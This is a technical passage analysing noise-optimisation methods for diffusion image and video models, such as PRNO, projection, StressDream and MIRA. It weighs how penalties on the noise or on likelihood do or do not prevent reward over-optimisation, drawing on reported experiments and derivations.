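Increasing the penalty weight barely affected PRNO's aesthetic score, which stayed between 6.91 and 7.02 and was higher at a weight of 4 than at 0.5. On Stable Diffusion, however, Tang and colleagues found that a larger weight slowed the rise in reward. They were optimising for darkness, which went against the prompt, so their reward conflicted more directly with the penalty.

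The weight also affects which penalty looks best, so a comparison at one fixed weight is weak evidence about which formula is better. At a weight of 2, PRNO and the moment-and-spectrum penalty are almost level on HPSv2, but at 4 PRNO is ahead. All three penalties had their best HPSv2 score at 4, the largest weight Hwang and Sung tried, so a larger one might have done better.

### Projection instead of a penalty

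Hwang and Sung's own method replaces the penalty with projection onto a set of noise-like vectors. It gave the largest improvement in any of these experiments. After 200 iterations on FLUX:

| Method | Aesthetic (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
| No penalty | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| PRNO, weight 2 | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.700 |
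| Two moments and spectrum | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
| Projecting the gradient only | 8.65 | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.768 |
| Projecting the gradient and the noise | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

(PickScore is on a scale 100 times smaller here than in the results of Tang and colleagues.)

The full method raised the aesthetic score by almost three points, and every held-out reward ended slightly above its starting value. Better tuning of PRNO does not close the gap. At a weight of 4, PRNO matched the projection method on PickScore and nearly matched it on HPSv2, but its aesthetic score was 6.99.

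Projecting only the gradient left ImageReward below its value for unoptimised images. This is consistent with the calculation that noise-like steps can still add up to a vector of the wrong length. Projecting the noise itself prevents this.

#### Does order matter after all?

Hwang and Sung tried the projection with several block sizes. A single block of 32,768 frequencies fixes the norm of the noise but lets a strong pattern remain. With this block, HPSv2 was 0.262 and PickScore was 0.211, both slightly worse than with no penalty. With blocks of 8, 16 or 32 frequencies, HPSv2 was between 0.294 and 0.311.

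The comparison of block sizes is the clearest evidence that patterns in the noise do harm and that controlling the noise's length is not always enough. It is more direct than the comparison between penalties because only the block size changes. The kurtosis penalty's good result remains unexplained, since that penalty cannot detect patterns.

#### Is it really three times faster?

Hwang and Sung state that their method reaches a comparable aesthetic score in 30% of the time that the best penalty takes, which matches their reported figures. Their method scored 7.120 after 60 iterations and 69.7 seconds, while the moment-and-spectrum penalty scored 7.133 after 200 iterations and 235.5 seconds, a time ratio of 29.6%. PickScore was 0.220 for both. Each iteration took about 1.2 seconds with either method, so the saving came from needing fewer iterations.

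However, the two runs probably differed in more than the method. Hwang and Sung's held-out scores for the penalty are identical to those Hwang and colleagues had published for 200 iterations, and Hwang and Sung mention that they include results from that earlier work. The earlier runs used Nesterov momentum, while the new method used Adam with a different learning rate and limit on gradient size. All of these affect how many iterations a method needs.

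Using the older figure does not seem to disadvantage the penalty. When Hwang and Sung varied the penalty's weight, the aesthetic score after optimisation was between 6.93 and 7.10, slightly lower than the figure they used. The gap after 200 iterations is also so large that the optimiser is unlikely to explain all of it. The speed-up is probably real, but the 30% figure applies to one reward, one model and one set of settings.

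#### Other models, prompts and measures

The projection method also outperformed the penalties on two other one-step models, though by a smaller margin. On SANA-Sprint it reached an aesthetic score of 8.16, compared with 7.57 to 7.61 for three penalties. On SD-Turbo it reached 8.57, compared with 7.52 to 7.58. The norm penalty did about as well as PRNO and the moment-and-spectrum penalty on both models, so the more elaborate penalties brought no clear benefit there.

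On 1,000 prompts with PickScore as the target, projection raised PickScore from 0.227 to 0.266, and the two penalties tested raised it to 0.244. Of the held-out rewards, HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but the aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.71 to 5.62. The conclusion can therefore depend on which held-out reward is used.

Hwang and Sung also checked whether optimisation made the images more like one another, using 1,125 images optimised for the aesthetic score. Two standard measures of diversity stayed close to their values for ordinary images. They then computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of image features in two collections and is smaller when the collections are more similar. The distance was 14.5 between two sets of ordinary images and about 26.5 between either set and the optimised images.

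They interpret this shift as genuine improvement, but the measure cannot show that. Any successful optimisation changes the distribution of images, even ideal optimisation that only makes the base model's best images more common. Images that the base model would never make could produce the same distance.

### A car whose possible futures are known

Seo and colleagues avoided this difficulty in one experiment with StressDream, their search for rare events in video models. They used a system simple enough to compute which outcomes are possible, so if StressDream finds a failure that the real system could never produce, the search has over-optimised.

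The system is a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. At each 0.05-second step, it has a 20% chance of turning the opposite way from the command. The car fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 metres. Seo and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on 4,000 random drives to predict the next image from the current one and the steering command. They trained a second network to estimate from an image how close the car was to failure.

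The test used 5,000 random starting points, each with a sequence of commands. The researchers computed from the true dynamics whether any combination of reversed commands could lead to failure. StressDream then received only the first image and the commands, and took 10 optimisation steps to make the predicted drive as unsafe as possible. A false alarm is a predicted failure on a drive that was certain to be safe.

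With the plausibility penalty, StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without it, false alarms became common. Classifier guidance, which applies the gradient during denoising instead of optimising the starting noise, also raised many false alarms. Random sampling rarely raised false alarms but missed many possible failures, even when it kept the worst of 10 predictions.

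This experiment tests more directly than any other here whether a penalty prevents out-of-distribution samples, because the true dynamics determine which alarms are false. But the model's noise has only 1,024 entries, far fewer than that of an image or video model. The test also ignores how probable an outcome is, so a failure that requires ten reversals in a row counts as possible even though its chance is about one in ten million.

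The main comparison also removes all three parts of the penalty (norm, isotropy and spectrum) at once, so it shows that the combination works but not how much each part contributes.

### Driving and robot videos

For realistic video, Seo and colleagues describe the desired event in words, such as "a collision occurs", and ask a vision-language model whether it happens in the generated video. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

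Computing the exact gradient with respect to the noise requires working backwards through 50 denoising steps, which did not fit in the memory of an 80 GB GPU for the driving model. The paper therefore computes the gradient with respect to the finished video and applies a multiple of it to the noise. This would be exact if the sampler's matrix of derivatives were a multiple of the identity. Both versions were tested on the smaller robot-arm model, and only the approximate gradient raised the reward. The paper suggests that the exact gradient may have vanished or lost precision over so many steps. Even with the approximation, 20 optimisation steps on the driving model take about 30 minutes.

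#### Steering towards accidents

StressDream's driving experiments used 100 scenes with safety-critical events of eight kinds and 200 scenes just before a collision. A model that the optimiser did not use judged how well each video matched the description and how good it looked. StressDream's videos matched the descriptions better than the best of several random videos made with the same budget.

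Without the penalty, the scores for quality and for matching the description both fell. Atypical noise would be expected to lower quality. The drop in matching is more telling, because the purpose of the optimisation was to improve matching. The optimiser had no penalty to satisfy, yet a second model scored its results lower, which is a sign of over-optimisation. However, that model may share some of the weaknesses of the vision-language model that supplied the reward.

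Seo and colleagues also steered two versions of the driving model towards collisions, one trained on collision videos and one not. Steered samples from the version without collision training matched the description less well than random samples from the other version. This is good evidence that penalised steering mostly selects from what a model can already produce. It therefore cannot reveal a danger that the model has never learned to represent.

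#### Predicting a robot's failures

The robot experiments covered six object-handling tasks. Seo and colleagues collected 100 failed real-world attempts, gave the video model the first image and the robot's actions from each, and had people judge whether the generated video showed a failure. Recall, the share of real failures that appeared in the videos, rose from 54% with random generation to 94% with StressDream.

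This is a large gain, and people provided the labels. But every attempt in the test set had failed, so recall doesn't measure false alarms, and a method that predicted failure every time would score 100%. The evidence that StressDream doesn't do this is a set of examples in which it made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, and did not make sticky sweets spill from an open bag.

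#### Training on safer demonstrations

Seo and colleagues then used the predicted failures to improve a robot's control policy, the network that chooses its actions. They started with 40 successful demonstrations per task and steered the video model to see whether the same actions could also have ended in failure. If so, the demonstration counted for a tenth as much in training. The policy's success rate, measured over 20 attempts per task, rose from 39% to 71%. The weighted training also did better than counting all demonstrations equally.

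This experiment compares ways of weighting demonstrations, so it does not isolate the penalty. It does provide indirect evidence about false alarms, which the recall test could not. If steering had found a failure in every demonstration, all of them would have had the same low weight. The gain over equal weighting therefore suggests that StressDream could distinguish risky actions from safer ones.

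## Can noise pass every test and still give a bad sample?

All the penalties so far depend only on the noise, not on the reward. They can therefore fail to detect that an optimiser has pushed the noise very far in one direction, if that direction itself looks like random noise. A linear reward is the simplest case, because the optimum under each penalty has an exact formula.

### A reward with a constant gradient

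Take a single noise vector for Stable Diffusion v1.5, with $d = 16{,}384$ entries, and suppose that

$$\frac{r(M(z))}{\gamma} = 10\, u \cdot z,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. The gradient then has length 10 everywhere. For an ordinary draw, $u \cdot z$ is a standard Gaussian number, so it measures how many standard deviations the noise has moved in the direction that the reward favours.

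With a log-density penalty, the optimiser maximises $10\,u\cdot z - \|z\|^2/2$. The maximum is at $z = 10u$, a vector of norm 10.

The norm penalty adds the volume term $(d-1)\log\|z\|$. For any given norm $\rho$, the reward is highest when $z$ points exactly along $u$, which leaves $10\rho - \rho^2/2 + (d-1)\log\rho$ to maximise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\rho^2 - 10\rho - (d-1) = 0, \qquad \rho = 5 + \sqrt{25 + 16{,}383} \approx 133.1.$$

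The reward-tilted distribution with $\alpha = \gamma$ has density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^2/2 + 10\,u\cdot z}$. This is a Gaussian with mean $10u$ and the usual identity covariance, so a draw from it is an ordinary noise vector plus $10u$.

| Noise vector | Distance along $u$ | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 0, give or take 1 | about 128.0 |
| Optimum with log-density penalty | 10 | 10 |
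| Optimum with norm penalty | 133.1 | 133.1 |
| Draw from the tilted distribution | 10, give or take 1 | about 128.4 |

The log-density optimum is the right distance along $u$ but loses all the randomness in the other 16,383 directions. The norm penalty restores the length by adding more of $u$, which makes the distance along $u$ thirteen times too large. Only the tilted draw has both the right distance along $u$ and the right length.

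A tilted draw is also unusual. A random draw from the base distribution reaches 10 along $u$ with probability of about $10^{-23}$, and the KL divergence between the tilted and base distributions is 50 nats. Under the KL-regularised objective, the gain in reward outweighs the penalty for this divergence. Moving the mean of the noise by 128 instead of 10 would raise the divergence to 8,192 nats.

The norm penalty also has the same optimum from every starting point, so all the images for a given prompt would be identical once the optimiser converged. PRNO has much the same problem. Its shuffled penalty depends mainly on the mean and the mean square of the entries, so its gradient is a combination of $z$ and the vector of ones. If the entries of $u$ average zero, PRNO's optimum also lies along $u$.

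#### How quickly does this happen?

With plain gradient ascent, a step size of 0.01 and no penalty, each step moves the noise by 0.1 along $u$. After 100 steps it has moved by 10, and the result has exactly the tilted distribution. For a linear reward, stopping at the right step therefore achieves the ideal objective without a penalty. With the norm penalty, the noise reaches about 84 along $u$ after 1,000 steps.

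The Adam optimiser is much faster. Tang and colleagues used it with a learning rate of 0.01. When the gradient is constant, Adam moves every entry by the full learning rate per step, however small the gradient. With 16,384 entries, the noise vector moves 1.28 per step, or 64 after 50 steps. About 80% of this movement is along a noise-like $u$, so the noise ends up about 51 standard deviations from its mean in that direction. Rescaling the vector to its typical length still leaves about 46. Real gradients change direction as the image changes, which slows the drift, but the example shows that 50 steps are enough for the drift to be large.

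### Why no fixed set of tests is enough

Let $u$ be a uniformly random direction, and let $R$ be the length of an independent draw of Gaussian noise. Then $Ru$ is exact Gaussian noise, because its direction is uniform and its length has the right distribution. So a test that wrongly rejects at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of genuine noise also rejects $Ru$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This applies to any test chosen before $u$, whether it checks kurtosis, checks the spectrum, or uses a neural network trained to recognise noise. For nearly every direction $u$, the vector of typical length along $u$ passes all of these tests.

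But a random draw would almost never go that far in a direction chosen in advance. The probability that $u \cdot z$ exceeds 128 is about $10^{-3560}$.

There is no contradiction, because every draw has length 128 along its own direction. A draw is unlikely to match a direction specified in advance, so only someone who knows the reward has reason to suspect the optimised vector.

Adding more tests does not solve this. A penalty could check $u \cdot z$ directly, but in this example $u \cdot z$ is the reward, up to a constant, so the penalty would counteract what the user wants. Checking every direction would not work either, because every draw fails the check along its own direction.

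Hwang and Sung's projection has the same weakness. For a linear reward, the projected gradient is the same noise-like vector at every step. Repeated steps would add more and more of that vector, which is in their set of acceptable noise.

Comparing several runs would reveal the problem. Two independent noise vectors of this size are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, whereas two fully optimised vectors would be identical. Hwang and Sung's optimised images stayed about as diverse as ordinary ones, so they showed no sign of collapsing to a single result.

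### Do real rewards favour noise-like directions?

The argument holds for nearly all directions, but the directions that matter for images may be among the exceptions. If reward gradients are smooth or otherwise patterned, the drift they cause is patterned too, and a test that depends on the order of the entries can detect it.

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such structure in *Spectral Evolution Search*. They added disturbances of equal size to eight frequency bands of the starting noise of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. Averaged over 100 prompts, the effect on the image fell steadily from the lowest band to the highest.

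They attribute this to images having most of their power at low frequencies. If the power at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $\|\omega\|^{-\beta}$, and the sampler treats each frequency separately, then it multiplies a small disturbance at that frequency by a factor proportional to $\|\omega\|^{-\beta/2}$. This agrees with the exact map for Gaussian images, $M(z) = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$, which multiplies each frequency by the square root of its power. With $\beta = 1$, in the middle of the range that Ye and colleagues consider typical, a disturbance at 16 times the frequency has a quarter of the effect.

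The same factor appears in the reward's gradient with respect to the noise, because backpropagation passes through the sampler. This gradient will therefore be strongest at low frequencies, unless the reward responds mostly to fine detail.

Ye and colleagues also searched for good noise without gradients, changing only some of its components. After 200 trial images per search, the aesthetic score was 6.49 when the search changed low frequencies, 5.96 for all frequencies and 5.84 for high frequencies. Changing a random set of directions, equal in number to the low-frequency ones, gave 5.66. For this reward at least, smooth patterns in the noise affect the score far more than noise-like ones.

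A test of the right frequencies can detect such a drift early. The search by Ye and colleagues changes one component in 256, which for Stable Diffusion v1.5 means 64 low-frequency numbers. For genuine noise, the squares of these numbers add up to 64 on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Moving the noise by 10 within this group adds about 100 to this sum, or nearly 9 standard deviations. The squared norm of the whole vector also increases by about 100, but that is only about half of its standard deviation.

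However, a draw from the tilted distribution contains the same shift of 10, so the test would flag the ideal solution too. A penalty strict enough to stop structured drift also blocks some of the improvement that the KL-regularised objective would allow.

#### Fine textures

Ye and colleagues report that PRNO still allows reward hacking even though it penalises the noise. They attribute this to high-frequency artefacts in the image, to which reward networks are often too sensitive. In four examples that optimised PickScore on SDXL, the score rose by roughly 3 to 4 points over 30 steps while unnatural patterns appeared in the textures. These examples were selected, so they show that the failure occurs but cannot be used to estimate how often.

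This may seem to conflict with their finding that high-frequency noise barely affects the image. A possible explanation is that their measurements concern the starting noise, whereas Tang and colleagues also optimise the noise that the sampler adds at every step. Noise added near the end passes through few further steps, so it could change textures more directly. A reward that is sensitive enough to fine detail could also outweigh the sampler's weak response to high-frequency noise.

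### Over-optimisation with the penalty switched on

Zhai and colleagues make the most direct experimental case against penalties on the noise. They compared PRNO with MIRA, their own method, which adds a penalty computed from the model's scores during sampling. Both methods optimised the noise of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for 50 iterations, using 45 prompts for single animals.

CMMD measures the distance between the optimised images and the base model's usual output by comparing their image features with those of 900 ordinary images. It was 0.281 for PRNO and 0.063 for MIRA. When PRNO optimised for darkness, it produced almost completely black pictures without the requested white cat.

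People also preferred MIRA in an online study with 100 volunteers. They saw two images for the same prompt and chose the one they would rather receive, and a vote for neither or both counted as half a win. With the aesthetic score as the target, MIRA won 80.3% of the comparisons with PRNO. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the target, it won only 55.75%.

#### A comparison at unequal rewards

The difficulty is that MIRA optimised the learned rewards much less. Zhai and colleagues report these average scores, with a separate run for each target:

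| Target reward | Ordinary sampling | Best of 50 | PRNO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.37 | 6.11 | 9.04 | 5.65 |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.285 |
| PickScore | 20.4 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by 0.28 and PRNO raised it by 3.68, about thirteen times as much. A method that hardly changes an image will stay close to the base model whatever its penalty does. To separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of making smaller changes, PRNO would have to be stopped early, or run with a larger penalty weight, so that both methods had the same aesthetic score.

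The volunteers' preference is still informative, because if most people prefer the image with the lower score, the extra 3.4 points of aesthetic score did not make up for what the image lost. GPT-4o, a language model that can judge images, chose PRNO's images over even ordinary ones in only 42% of comparisons for this target. That is clear evidence of over-optimisation at the settings used, but it does not show that MIRA's penalty is the better remedy.

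Brightness and darkness allow a fairer comparison. MIRA achieved 87% of PRNO's gain in brightness and 84% of its gain in darkness, and GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images in 78% of the brightness comparisons and 64% of the darkness comparisons. This is better evidence for MIRA than the human votes, although GPT-4o's instructions to favour soft, natural lighting and avoid completely white or black images put strongly optimised images at a disadvantage.

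On all three learned rewards, best-of-50 scored higher than MIRA and took about a third of the time (1.6 minutes instead of 5). Zhai and colleagues also gave MIRA the same running time as DAS, a method that samples from an approximation of the tilted distribution. With the aesthetic reward, MIRA beat DAS on only 17 of 45 prompts (37.8%), and with so few prompts, chance could explain the result. MIRA won 78% of the comparisons for darkness and 80% for brightness.

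#### How bad is the penalised method?

The size of the problem varies between studies. Tang and colleagues found that the penalty stopped held-out rewards from falling when they optimised the aesthetic score. If the penalty kept the noise statistics equally steady for Zhai and colleagues, their images were worse even though the noise passed its tests. Tang and colleagues also report a higher HPSv2 score, 0.324 after about five minutes of optimisation, compared with 0.287 in the table above. The prompts differ, and Zhai and colleagues may not have run PRNO at its best settings.

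Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, tested the same noise optimiser with its official settings, except that they used 100 sampling steps. Optimising for PickScore raised it from 0.218 to 0.289. Two held-out rewards also rose slightly (HPSv2 from 0.279 to 0.290 and ImageReward from 0.339 to 0.396), while the aesthetic score fell from 5.23 to 5.08, so any over-optimisation was mild.

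DAS raised every held-out reward in that test, with ImageReward reaching 0.871. Yet in a blind study with 16 participants and 800 comparisons, people ranked the noise optimiser slightly above DAS, at an average of 2.04 against 2.15, where 1 is best. Kim and colleagues' own method came first with 1.81.

Kim and colleagues report a much worse outcome when the target was a small file size, with ImageReward falling to −1.54. That result may have little to do with PRNO, because Tang and colleagues left the penalty out of their own file-size experiment.

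Another experiment by Zhai and colleagues is consistent with the linear example. As they increased the number of sampling steps, PRNO's aesthetic score rose steadily, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. They regard this rise as a sign of reward hacking. But more steps also mean more noise entries to optimise, and a vector with more entries can go further in one direction without exceeding its typical length. The limit is 128 for the starting noise alone and 914 for a 50-step stochastic sampler. The reward should therefore rise with more steps, whether or not the images get worse.

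### Does MIRA's argument show that noise penalties must fail?

Zhai and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that an optimiser has to constrain the images directly. It rests on their Proposition 1, that two noise vectors can be close together while the distributions of images they lead to are far apart.

The proof uses a one-dimensional process that starts at $z$ and repeats $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t$ for $T$ steps, where each $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The result is Gaussian, with a mean of $\theta^T z$ and a variance that does not depend on $z$. For two starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$ and $|\theta| > 1$, the KL divergence between the outcomes is

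$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2 - 1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T} - 1)}\,(z_1 - z_2)^2.$$

The formula is correct, and a large enough $\theta$ makes the divergence arbitrarily large for any two different starting points. But the process is a poor model of a diffusion sampler, which produces images on a fixed scale. With $\theta = 2$ and 50 steps, the process turns noise of standard deviation 1 into outputs of standard deviation around $10^{15}$.

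A more basic problem is that PRNO does not limit the distance from the starting noise. Zhai and colleagues describe earlier work as limiting the size of noise updates, whereas PRNO checks whether the current vector has the statistics of Gaussian noise. Two independent draws for Stable Diffusion are about 181 apart, yet both normally pass and lead to different images, as they should. The penalty has not failed if a small change in the noise turns one ordinary picture into another.

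The linear example establishes that noise penalties are insufficient when the set of tests is fixed and the reward direction is noise-like. The proposition does not establish that they are insufficient.

#### The penalty in MIRA

MIRA aims to penalise the KL divergence between the images that the sampler produces from the optimised noise $z$ and those that it produces from the original noise $z_0$. It replaces this divergence with a sum over the sampling steps:

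$$\text{loss} = -r(x_0) + \beta\,(S_0 - S), \qquad S = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t)\|^2.$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished image, $s(x_t)$ is the score at step $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at that step, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The algorithm computes $S_0$, the same sum for the original noise, once at the start.

The reference for this comparison is narrower than the base model because it includes only images generated from one starting vector, $z_0$. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step can still produce many images from $z_0$. In the experiments, however, the optimiser controls all the injected noise, so each noise vector gives exactly one image. The KL divergence is then infinite whenever two vectors give different images, so the penalty cannot be an estimate of it.

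The derivation has problems even for a sampler that does add fresh noise. It begins with a valid step: the divergence between the final images is at most the divergence between the complete sampling paths. The path divergence has a simple form that the paper does not use. After the first step, the rule for getting from one noisy image to the next is the same whether the path began at $z$ or at $z_0$, so all the later terms cancel. If the first step is Gaussian with mean $m(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the path divergence is just

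$$\frac{\|m(z) - m(z_0)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Zhai and colleagues instead keep a term for every step, and replace the score at each noisy image with the gradient of the log density of a single sampling step. The score averages over all the earlier states that could have led to $x_t$, while this gradient refers to only one of them. On a sampled path, the squared gradient times $\sigma_t^2$ is the squared length of the noise injected at that step. Taken literally, the substitution would make $S$ the squared norm of the injected noise, and MIRA another penalty on the noise. The algorithm uses the network's estimated score, so it does not reduce exactly to such a penalty.

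#### A penalty that can become a bonus

The penalty is the difference between two positive sums, so it is negative whenever $S$ exceeds $S_0$. A KL divergence cannot be negative, and neither can an upper bound on one. Zhai and colleagues observed small negative values and attributed them to sampling error, but the formula allows them even without it.

With this sign, the penalty always pushes the optimiser to increase $S$, because $S_0$ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. It rewards making an image's scores larger even when they are already larger than the original's. The penalty also doesn't depend on the scores' direction, so it would be zero if every score kept its length but pointed the opposite way.

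Kim and colleagues' method avoids both problems. It leaves the noise alone and optimises the vector that represents an empty prompt, which diffusion models use alongside the real prompt to guide each step. Changing this vector changes the rule for every step, so the path divergence does need a term for each one. Each term is proportional to

$$\|\tilde\epsilon(x_t, \phi') - \tilde\epsilon(x_t, \phi)\|^2,$$

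where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise in $x_t$, and $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the original and optimised vectors. The method takes the difference between two predictions for the same noisy image before squaring it, so the term is never negative and is zero only when the predictions agree.

MIRA may still work in practice despite its flawed derivation, and its results for brightness and darkness suggest that its penalty does something useful. But the plot showing almost no drift during optimisation is weak support, because it measures drift by the quantity that MIRA is built to control. The CMMD distances and human votes are more independent evidence.

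### Typical noise and the prompt

Even perfect Gaussian noise does not guarantee an image that matches its prompt. The penalties depend only on $z$, so a noise vector gets the same penalty whatever the prompt. Image models sometimes miss part of a prompt under ordinary sampling, and a reward that ignores the prompt may favour those cases. If one ordinary draw in a thousand gives a pale duck for "black duck", an optimiser for brightness can search for such draws without making the noise atypical.

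Best-of-N selection is a useful check because all its candidates come from ordinary noise. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) warns that a search guided by an aesthetic score may ignore important details of the prompt, and that one guided by a CLIP score may give up visual quality. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, best-of-50 with the aesthetic reward had a CLIP score of 24.1 for matching the prompt, closer to PRNO's 23.0 than to MIRA's 26.0, even though it never used atypical noise.

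Adding a prompt-matching score to the reward addresses this more directly than a stricter penalty on the noise would. The optimiser can also exploit errors in that score, so the gain depends on the score's accuracy.

### Shortcuts among ordinary images

Like best-of-N, a penalty on the noise does not correct errors in the reward. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) suggests searching in small steps around one starting vector to reduce overfitting to the reward. This may limit how much the search exploits the reward's biases, but it does not make the reward more accurate.

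The ideal KL-regularised solution has the same limitation, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, identifies as a cause of reward hacking. It can make a rare flaw common. Suppose that 1% of ordinary images have a flaw that adds 3 points to the reward and is unrelated to anything else that affects the score. In the tilted distribution, the share of flawed images is 17% for $\alpha = 1$ and 80% for $\alpha = 0.5$. The base model already produces such images once in a hundred attempts, so a test for atypical noise should not be expected to reject them.

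Noise optimisation with a capped penalty, such as PRNO, can favour a rare kind of image over a common one for a slightly higher score, because the penalty is almost zero for most ordinary noise vectors.

Correcting shortcuts requires better information about quality, so *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* fine-tunes a model on several rewards at once. An additional reward helps only if it scores the flawed images lower. Combining rewards that all measure spatial relations poorly would probably still fail to penalise an object in the wrong place.

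## Why not penalise the likelihood of the finished sample?

A penalty on the noise judges a picture only by the random numbers behind it. A more direct safeguard would be to add the log-likelihood of the picture itself, under the base model, to the reward:

$$\max_x \; r(x) + \gamma \log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

Methods for restoring images use the same form. *PatchNR* (2022) combines a term for how well the restored image fits the measurements with the log-likelihood of its small patches under a flow model. In Bayesian terms, the result is the most probable image given the measurements.

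### What a noise penalty leaves out

With a deterministic sampler, a flow model turns each noise vector into a different sample, so $z$ and $x = M(z)$ determine each other. The change-of-variables formula then gives

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) = \log p(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the noise. The determinant in the second term is the factor by which $M$ scales a small volume around $z$. Images have high density where $M$ squeezes a large region of noise into a small region of images. A penalty on $z$ alone leaves out the second term.

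If $M$ stretches space equally everywhere, as it does when images follow a Gaussian distribution, the volume term is constant and does not affect the optimum. The likelihood bonus then pulls the noise towards the zero vector, just as a log-density penalty on the noise does.

The volume term is also expensive. Ben-Hamu and colleagues write it as an integral along the sampling path,

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) = \log p(z) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} u_t(x_t)\, dt,$$

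where $u_t$ is the model's velocity, here with time running from noise to data. The divergence adds up the derivatives of each velocity component with respect to its own coordinate. For Stable Diffusion's latent, an exact calculation needs 16,384 such derivatives at every step. A cheaper estimate uses a vector $v$ of random signs, because the average of $v^\top (\partial u/\partial x)\, v$ equals the divergence. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, put the cost of the divergence at roughly twice that of the score. Gradient-based optimisation costs more again, because it has to differentiate the divergence.

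Karczewski and colleagues also show that a stochastic sampler can keep a running estimate of its sample's log density from the scores and injected noise it already uses to generate the sample. The formula includes a sum of squared score lengths, as MIRA's penalty does, but also a noise term that MIRA omits. With an imperfect network, the estimate is too high on average. Even so, across 512 samples from each of two models, it had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999 with the deterministic sampler's log-likelihood. The result that the estimate is too high on average assumes random noise, so it does not carry over to noise chosen by an optimiser.

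The computation required is therefore an obstacle, but perhaps not a decisive one. The more serious objection is that images with high likelihood can still be unusual.

### House numbers that score higher than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the likelihood under this model of images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They repeated the test with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

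The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |
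| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |

Each CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between photographs and house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigns a typical house number a density about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical photograph, yet it never generates anything that looks like a house number.

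Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not help. The problem does not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gives photographs a lower likelihood than it gives house numbers.

#### Which term is responsible?

Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's likelihood into its two parts. The noise density was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as one would want, but the volume term was higher and outweighed this difference. The volume term, which a noise penalty leaves out, was therefore the misleading one in this case.

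However, house numbers still scored higher when the researchers rebuilt Glow so that its volume term was the same for every image, so the noise density alone can also be misleading. The researchers attribute the higher scores to house numbers having about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but 11% to 21% less variance in each colour channel. If log density falls with distance from the average image, images that vary less around it score higher. Under a Gaussian model with 3,072 dimensions, halving the images' variance in every direction raises their expected log density by 768 nats. Reducing the contrast of real images also raised their likelihood under Glow.

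In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) find that flow models learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images. A plain image whose neighbouring pixels match could therefore have a high likelihood whatever it shows.

#### Entropy hides the distance

Caterini et al. (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, attribute the effect to entropy. If images come from a distribution $q$ with entropy $H(q)$, their average log-likelihood under a model $p$ is

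$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Images far from the model's distribution can still have a high average likelihood if their own entropy is low. The table gives 2.057 bits per dimension for the model trained on house numbers, so their entropy is at most that. Their KL divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least $2.389 - 2.057 = 0.332$ bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. This puts house numbers far from the model's distribution, although their average likelihood is higher than that of photographs.

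### What the densest images look like

Karczewski and colleagues looked for the images that diffusion models assign the highest density. They ran an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then finished the image with the stochastic sampler's update, leaving out the fresh noise it normally adds. For Gaussian data, this leads to the highest-density clean image compatible with the noisy one, but for real images it is an approximation.

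On a CIFAR-10 model, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image had a higher likelihood than the method's output at any noise level tested.

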